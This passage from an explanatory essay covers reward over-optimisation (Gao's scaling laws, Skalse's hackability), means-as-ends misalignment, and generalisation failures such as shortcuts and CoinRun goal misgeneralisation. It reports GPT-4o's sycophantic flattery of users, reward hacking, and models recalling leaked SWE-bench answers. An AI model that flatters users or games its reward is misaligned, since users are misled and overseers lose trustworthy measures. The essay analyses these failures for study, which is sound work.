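The example puts the reward model's one huge mistake where a mistake is most likely, on an answer people would rarely have judged. If they judged 1,000 pairs of answers drawn from the starting model, only about two pairs would include the bluff. Mistakes in the two directions also don't cancel out, because training makes the highest-scoring answers more common and so amplifies only the mistakes that raise an answer's score. Had the reward model scored the bluff −4, training would have made a rare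 answer rarer, which would have harmed nobody.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

### Gao's experiment, and what later work did to it

Drawing the real curve requires the true value of a great many answers, and therefore many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores were treated as the true values. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. All the models came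 from the GPT-3 family, which is now old and small.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Best-of-n moves the output by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

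reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. (In the original they are α and β, but β already has a job here.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola. With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.2 it peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that makes the result worse.

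Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the formula still predicted the results well. This was a useful test because a curve chosen to fit old data may fail on new data. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it has an infinite slope at the origin, where they say it probably doesn't hold.

Bigger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of any size did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, which suggests that KL is a poor unit for comparing methods.

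Their explanation of the two constants separates two effects that people tend to lump together under Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true reward, because the other point is noise. This shortfall is unavoidable with a noisy measure and reduces a, but the true score still rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mostly to answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They see this effect mainly in b.

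If the proxy fails because the answers have moved away from those the reward model was trained on, people can compare the new answers and engineers can fit a new reward model to those comparisons. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score. Refitting would not reduce the part of the loss that comes from noise.

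The main finding has held up even for direct alignment methods, which skip the separate reward model and train the language model straight on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested three of these methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and found consistent over-optimisation in each.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

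√(the smaller of ln M and K).

The theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed across answers. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by Δ standard deviations produces a KL of Δ²/2, so a KL limit of K allows a shift of √(2K), and doubling the gain takes four times the KL. The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of 2M draws, which lies only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises this ceiling by about 38%. More data allows more optimisation, but the KL limit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

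They tested the data half with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The tests clearly separated the law from the logarithm only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The experiment used best-of-n and reweighted stored answers by the exponential formula above, but did not train any policy. It also still used a model in place of humans.

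In Gao's 2022 experiments, the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings, and it seems to. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared training with a KL penalty to training with a bonus for varied output and no tie to the starting model. At 2.8 billion parameters, the version with the bonus over-optimised rapidly unless the learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁷ or lower, while the version with the penalty remained stable at ten times that rate. In the same paper, a KL value that accompanied severe over-optimisation at 2.8 billion parameters did not do so at 1 or 6.9 billion. So the penalty can matter a good deal in practice, but no particular KL value is safe for every model.

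### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

If stopping at the right point is so delicate, one would like a proxy that never needs stopping. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this wish an exact form. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

expected proxy reward of π′ > expected proxy reward of π, but

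expected true reward of π′ < expected true reward of π.

They are *unhackable* if no such pair exists, in which case no improvement on the proxy can ever do harm.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no two of the eight possible combinations of rooms are ranked in opposite orders by the proxy and the owner.

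That result depends on the robot making a definite choice. If it can choose at random, the proxy is hackable. A policy of cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

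Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one has the same expected value for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy does each thing in each situation. If two such sums both vary and rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. Random policies make every small change available. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. If the robot is restricted to a finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't simply a copy of the true reward.

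The theorem is strong, but it relies on a very demanding definition, which Skalse and colleagues themselves call "arguably too strict". A robot that fully maximised the attic-and-bedroom proxy would still clean both rooms, for a true value of 2 out of 3, which is not disastrous. The definition also counts a dishwashing proxy as hackable if there is some way to solve climate change while neglecting the dishes, even though no robot would find it by chance. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to find out how much harm a given proxy does with a given amount of optimisation.

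*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding standard. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and says reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy earned. In the example with three answers, the true average at β = 0.8 is 0.39, which is past its peak but still above the 0.30 that the model started with, so the model is over-optimised but not hacking in this sense. At β = 0.5 the average is below 0.30, so the model is hacking. A threshold like this makes guarantees possible again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, for its own method, that no optimal policy on the repaired reward does worse than the reference policy.

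### Means and ends

So far the proxy's errors have come from too little data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an error that more data of the same kind can't remove. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables better will serve them when it should have looked for healthier ice cream.

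They show how badly this can go in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and then the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves earns a true average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy is right about everything except the stepping stone, which it scores +1 instead of −1. Always moving earns about 0.21 per step on this proxy, because the agent still spends nearly all its time waiting. Sitting on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The best policy on the proxy therefore walks to the stepping stone and stays there, earning a true reward of −1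 per step, the worst any policy can do.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of confusion between a state's own reward and its promise of later reward has this effect, once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how such confusion could arise. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they reasonably prefer the one that ends in a promising position. But the standard Bradley–Terry fit treats these preferences as comparisons of the total reward within each clip, so it counts the promise as part of the reward. If the clips are single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals the state's promise plus a constant, which is enough to produce the worst policy in the three-state environment.

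The theorems cover only three states and an idealised person, so applying them to anything bigger relies on analogy, but the analogies are fairly good. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned from human feedback. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also put the boat race in this category, because its targets were a means of getting boats round the course. The reward in Montezuma's Revenge had much the same mistake as the boat race's points system, even though it was learned from feedback rather than written by hand.

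### Thumbs up for flattery

Games provide clear examples of this problem, but it also occurs in products that companies test before release. In two cases, the developer published an account.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

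The reward for a model like this is a weighted mixture of signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

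A modest reweighting of the reward signals can change which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 and a flattering answer 0, while the thumbs signal scores them 0 and 2. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the primary signal 1 − w, the candid answer scores 1 − w in total and the flattering one 2w. The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Training therefore favours candour at a weight of 0.30 and flattery at 0.40, although neither signal has changed.

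Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users went well, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and the company launched anyway because the users in the trial liked it. But the new reward also measured something close to whether users liked an answer. A test that uses the same proxy as the training will pass whatever the training produces, including flattery. Gao's experiments couldn't have shown this failure, because their labels were true by definition. OpenAI's labels were honest reports of what people liked at the time, and the mistake was to treat them as a measure of what was good for those people. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement on the episode, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

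OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including some to memory and to the freshness of the data. The evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal caused the problem is therefore only suggestive. There is stronger evidence that the objective as a whole was responsible, because the earlier version had the same pretraining and behaved acceptably.

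### Goblins

The other case is better documented. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase caused little alarm at the time. The habit got worse with GPT-5.4, and investigators then found where it was concentrated.

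ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of all other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions explain some of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with these words higher, which no one had intended. Presumably, mentioning a goblin is a fair sign of playfulness when such mentions are rare, much as hitting a target in CoastRunners is a fair sign of progress when the boat is racing.

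So far, this example strongly supports the training objective as the explanation. Responses containing one word scored slightly higher, and over many updates the model began to use that word too often. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. It does not report a controlled comparison of training with and without the signal, so the causal claim rests on the audit and the timing, but the audit is specific enough to be convincing.

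But the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that as they rose with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the words.

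Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for some of the spread. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The ordinary next-token loss rewards the model for predicting whatever creatures appear in those examples. This loop still fits the objective view, since at each stage the model learned what a training score rewarded.

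The Nerdy reward explains the rise during reinforcement learning itself less well. It applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, so the model could have mentioned goblins only in those answers and received just as much reward. The reward doesn't explain why the model also mentioned them elsewhere.

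## The case for generalisation: from training examples to new examples

People who explain failures mainly by generalisation see the spread of the goblins as normal in machine learning. No number of training examples fully determines what a model will do with other inputs, so something besides the score on those examples must determine it. Learning theory's strongest results cover the easiest version of this problem, where the new inputs are of the same kind as the training examples.

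### What the theory promises

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't recur in new ones. An extreme case is a spam filter that stores its 800 training emails with their labels and calls every other email "not spam". It makes no mistakes on the training emails. If 40% of new emails are spam, it gets that 40% wrong, so its generalisation gap is 40 percentage points.

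How large can the gap get? For a single model that someone fixed before seeing the examples, the answer is much like the margin of error in an opinion poll. If m examples come independently from the distribution, the chance that the model's error rate on them differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most

2 × e^(−2mε²).

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 3 percentage points, that is about 3 in 100 million. But training chooses a model after looking at the examples, and with many candidates to choose from, some will do well on those examples by luck. A crude remedy is to add up the risks. If there are H candidates, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most H times the chance for one. Setting this total equal to d and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − d, every candidate satisfies

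gap ≤ √((ln H + ln(2/d)) / 2m).

With about a million candidates (2 to the power 20), 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, ln H is 13.9 and ln(2/d) is 3.7. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00088, and the square root of that is 0.03. So, with at least 95% probability, a filter with a training error of 1% will have an error of at most 4% on new emails, however the engineers picked it from the million. The number of candidates has little effect because only its logarithm appears in the bound. With a million million candidates, the square root would rise to 0.04, and the filter's error on new emails would be at most 5%.

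All this assumes that the training examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. When the set of candidates is infinite, ln H is replaced with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the set can fit arbitrary labels. Capacity doesn't always depend on the number of parameters. For example, the family of sine waves with adjustable frequency has only one parameter but infinite capacity.

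A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln H is about 11 billion. With a million training examples, the bound is about 74. A gap in error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless. Reducing it to 10% would take about 550 billion examples.

When the bound is useless, this theorem can't explain why a network succeeds, but the network may still succeed, as large networks often do.

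### Networks that can memorise

One possible explanation was that large networks can't in practice reach most of those settings, so that their real capacity is modest. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result, without changing any settings. One network, with 1.6 million parameters, gave these results:

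| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised every random label, and training took only a little longer than before. Its test accuracy was no better than guessing, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

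The generalisation gap was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the network and the training procedure were the same. A bound on the gap that depends only on what the network can fit must hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points. Zhang and colleagues also switched off regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage complicated fits, such as a penalty on large weights. Test accuracy on the true labels was 89.05% with random image cropping and a weight penalty, and 85.75% without either. Regularisation helped, but most of the generalisation didn't depend on it.

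Another result from the same period made the number of parameters look even less informative about how well a model generalises. Statistics textbooks teach that as a model grows, its test error first falls, because it can represent more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts fitting noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended this curve to larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They trained simple networks on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of adjustable features. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every example exactly, and the classifier had no predictive ability at that point. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

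Their explanation is that a model with barely enough features needs a contorted curve to pass through every point, while one with many more can fit the same points in many ways, including smooth ones. In a small example, they fitted curves to ten points and measured the overall size of the weights, which is smaller for smoother curves. It was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in modern networks. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong, and test error peaked at the size where the network could only just fit the training set. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again as a single network trained for longer. Extra data moves the peak towards larger models, so a model of fixed size can end up at the peak. In a translation task,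 some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

"Deep Double Descent" proposes that test error can peak when the number of training examples is close to a training procedure's *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples on which the procedure gets training error down to nearly zero. The hypothesis is informal (the 10% cutoff for "nearly zero" is a rule of thumb), and the peaks were strongest when some labels were wrong.

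Double descent is now mostly of historical interest. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early remove it. But double descent and the random-label results together showed that a model can have enough capacity to memorise its training data and still generalise.

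### Inductive bias, and whether it solves the puzzle

When many solutions fit the training data perfectly, the learning method's inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, and its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and a correct output of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example exactly.

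| Weights | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for a new input, (1, 0.9) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and −9 | 1 | 1.9 | 181 |

All three solutions have a training loss of zero. Gradient descent starting with both weights at 0 reaches the first, because the two inputs are equal and so both weights always change by the same amount. That solution also has the smallest sum of squared weights, although nothing in the loss favours small weights. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient descent converges to this kind of small-weight solution for linear models in general.

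Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a *soft inductive bias* explains how neural networks can memorise noise and yet generalise from structured data. A method with this bias rules out no solution but prefers simple ones among those that fit. His main example is a polynomial with many terms, trained with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial learns a straight line, because using the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher terms to fit the noise. So a model far simpler than a neural network can also both memorise noise and generalise.

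Wilson also has a theorem to offer, and it is an old one. Before seeing the data, give each candidate model h a share P(h), with all the shares adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every candidate satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2m).

If all H candidates have the same share, 1/H, this becomes the earlier bound, except that 1/d replaces 2/d because this bound limits errors in one direction only. Unequal shares tighten the bound for models with larger shares and loosen it for the others. A convenient choice is to set each model's share to roughly 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits needed to describe the model. Then ln(1/P) is about 0.69 × C, so the bound depends on the trained model's compressed size, not its number of parameters.

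The trained model must still be highly compressible. With a million examples, a bound of 10% on the gap requires compressing the model to about 3.6 kilobytes, whereas a billion 16-bit parameters normally take up 2 gigabytes. Researchers have obtained useful bounds this way at smaller scales. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

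This bound can also distinguish true labels from random ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and storing a random choice among ten classes for each takes about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorised these random labels can't be compressed below that size, so the bound on its generalisation gap is about 1.07. Since the gap can't exceed 1, the bound gives no guarantee for this network.

Sterkenburg and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics of such bounds, but they deny that appealing to simplicity explains why networks generalise. The finite-class bound would hold for any million candidates, however complicated, because it depends only on how many there are. Wilson's argument depends on individual models being simple, but the same model can have a short description in one code and a long one in another. The bound is small only if the models that fit the data happen to be short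 in a code chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the data. They think calling the preference for simple models "Occam's razor" makes this assumption look like an established principle. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly argues that soft preferences can't guarantee against overfitting unless they happen to suit the problem.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Wilson himself relies on evidence that both real-world data and neural networks lean towards low complexity, and he calls it an open question why larger networks seem to compress better. The compression bound is a good certificate for a network that already exists, because it can be calculated from the training error and the size of the compressed file. But the critics seem right that it can't guarantee in advance that a network trained on another kind of data will compress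 too.

Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes one line of research that attributes it to gradient descent and another that attributes it to the network's architecture. Wilson thinks gradient descent isn't essential, citing an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues picked parameter settings at random until one fitted the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If that holds for larger networks, solutions that generalise take up much more of the space of possible settings than solutions that don't. On either account, the bias is largely a by-product of choices engineers made for other reasons, which is much of the reason the generalisation view is persuasive.

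### When the test has leaked

Engineers seldom calculate these bounds. Instead, they hold out test data, and the finite-class formula shows why this works so well. If a model is final before anyone tests it, H is 1. With 500 test problems and d = 0.05, its score will be within about 6 points of its true success rate, even if it has a billion parameters.

But the model must not have trained on the test problems. Suppose it can solve 60% of new problems, and 30% of the test problems were in its training data, all of which it gets right. Its score will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. The extra 12 points come from memory, and nobody could tell that from the score alone. Developers who train on much of the public internet can easily include a published test by accident.

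SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, had this problem. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks from public software projects. A model gets a bug description and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

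OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have known from training. A separate judging model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. The three models questioned could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

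The audit also found an error that lowers scores. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Most of these faults were tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for things the description never mentioned. If the faulty problems can't be solved without leaked knowledge of the benchmark, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Leaked knowledge is especially valuable near that ceiling because it helps a model guess what a faulty test requires.

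This is strong evidence that the test had leaked, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the leak added to scores. The Decoder, a news site, also noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in this conclusion, since a contaminated test can inflate its rivals' scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the same concern soon arose about that test. According to OpenAI's follow-up, which investigated it in a similar way, leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

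### What a small gap leaves open

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that even with a clean test and a tight bound, this kind of guarantee applies only to the same loss and distribution. Both restrictions matter for safety.

If the loss measures the wrong thing, a small generalisation gap means that the model will reliably keep doing the wrong thing on new examples. For example, a reward model may be guaranteed to predict which new chatbot answers get a thumbs-up with an error of at most 4%, even if users are approving of flattery. The bound also limits only the average error, so all the permitted errors may fall on the same rare kind of case.

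The 4% figure holds only for answers from the same distribution as those it was measured on, so it no longer applies once over-optimisation has moved the chatbot's answers away from them.

The distribution can also be wrong from the start. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector whose training and test pictures all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may be relying on the grass. Suppose it was chosen from a million candidates using 10,000 pictures, so that the bound on its gap is 3%. Its error on pictures of cows standing on sand could still be anything from 0% to 100%. Ten times as many pictures of the same fields would lower the bound to about 1% but would not narrow the range of possible error on sand.

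## The case for generalisation: from familiar situations to new ones

The cow detector's error on sand could be anything because its training pictures don't determine which rule it learns. Suppose every picture shows either a cow on grass or a scene with neither. Four simple rules then get every picture right:

| Rule for answering "cow" | Cow on grass | No cow, no grass | Cow on sand | Empty field |
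|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cow | yes | no | yes | no |
| There is grass | yes | no | no | yes |
| There is a cow and there is grass | yes | no | no | no |
| There is a cow or there is grass | yes | no | yes | yes |

All four rules score perfectly on the training pictures and on test pictures of the same kind. On the two new kinds of picture, they give every possible combination of answers between them. A better loss function wouldn't separate them, because their outputs are identical on every picture it scores.

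Researchers call this underspecification, and it gets worse quickly as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways. If the training examples cover 1,000 of these combinations, about 17 million rules (2 to the power of 24) fit all the examples, and each gives a different set of answers for the remaining 24 combinations. The learning method's inductive bias determines which rule the model learns. On the generalisation view, many failures begin with a rule that no engineer deliberately chose.

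### When the situations change

In a distribution shift, some situations are more or less common in use than they were in training. If only the frequencies change, the effect is easy to calculate. For example, a detector that gets 1% of grass pictures and 60% of sand pictures wrong has an average error of 1.6% if one picture in a hundred shows sand and the rest show grass, but 30.5% if half show sand. The effect is harder to predict when the training and test pictures contain no sand, because then nobody has measured the error rate on sand.

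Adversarial inputs are the worst case, since somebody picks them to make the model fail. The relevant loss is then the highest that any small change to an input can produce, which may be far above the average. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and puts the sum through the sigmoid function. Raising or lowering each pixel by 0.02 at random typically moves the sum by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change move the sum in the same direction, for a total of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. This can lower the probability of "cow" from 73% to 27%, and a person might not notice the change to the image.

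### The pneumonia classifier

Grass is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. Other shortcuts can be much harder to spot. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut in a set of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. According to the labels, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

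They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| New X-rays from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and the NIH, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| The NIH only | 0.733 |
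| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the mixture than at either hospital alone. This is easier to explain if it was using the hospital as a clue, as well as the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the mixture came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Given pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, someone who knew only which hospital each came from would rank 73% of the pairs correctly and have to guess on another 25%, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked the test set by hospital alone.

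The X-rays contained enough information to identify the hospital they came from. A second network, trained to do this, correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia network would exploit clues to where an X-ray was taken, using training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of two sites. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the training sites. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one site as at the other, the network did better on new X-rays from those sites, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused the problem, although Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia and the researchers couldn't rule out other differences between hospitals.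 An ordinary held-out test would have shown only the improvement, because its X-rays would have come from the training sites.

### The coin agent

A learned shortcut makes a classifier give wrong answers, but it can lead a reinforcement learning agent to carry out a whole series of actions towards the wrong goal.

Researchers built CoinRun, the game the coin agent played, to measure generalisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes levels in which a character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program can generate any number of different levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

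Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent learned to reach it reliably, but when the researchers moved the coin to a random spot within reach, the agent generally ran on to the end of the level.

The agent still collected many coins, because they were often in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed fewer coins than one that couldn't see the coin, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

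They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some training levels. Changing just 2% of levels made the failure much less common, and changing more reduced it further.

So few levels are enough because they make always running right score slightly worse than heading for the coin. Suppose an agent that always runs right misses 45% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, the agent loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level, which is less than 1% of the maximum. In the original levels, it lost no points. Heading for the coin doesn't lower the score in the other 98% of levels, so nothing outweighs this small penalty, whereas in the driving example an opposing pressure could outweigh the penalty from rare hazards.

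### Losing an ability and pursuing the wrong goal

The coin agent still played well after the coin moved, which makes its failure one of goal misgeneralisation and not a loss of ability.

To identify goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the model's path is under two explanations: it was heading for some goal, or it was reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules, with no goal. If the path looks goal-directed but earns low reward, they count it as goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability of more than 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in anything much larger, so for most systems people have to judge by eye.

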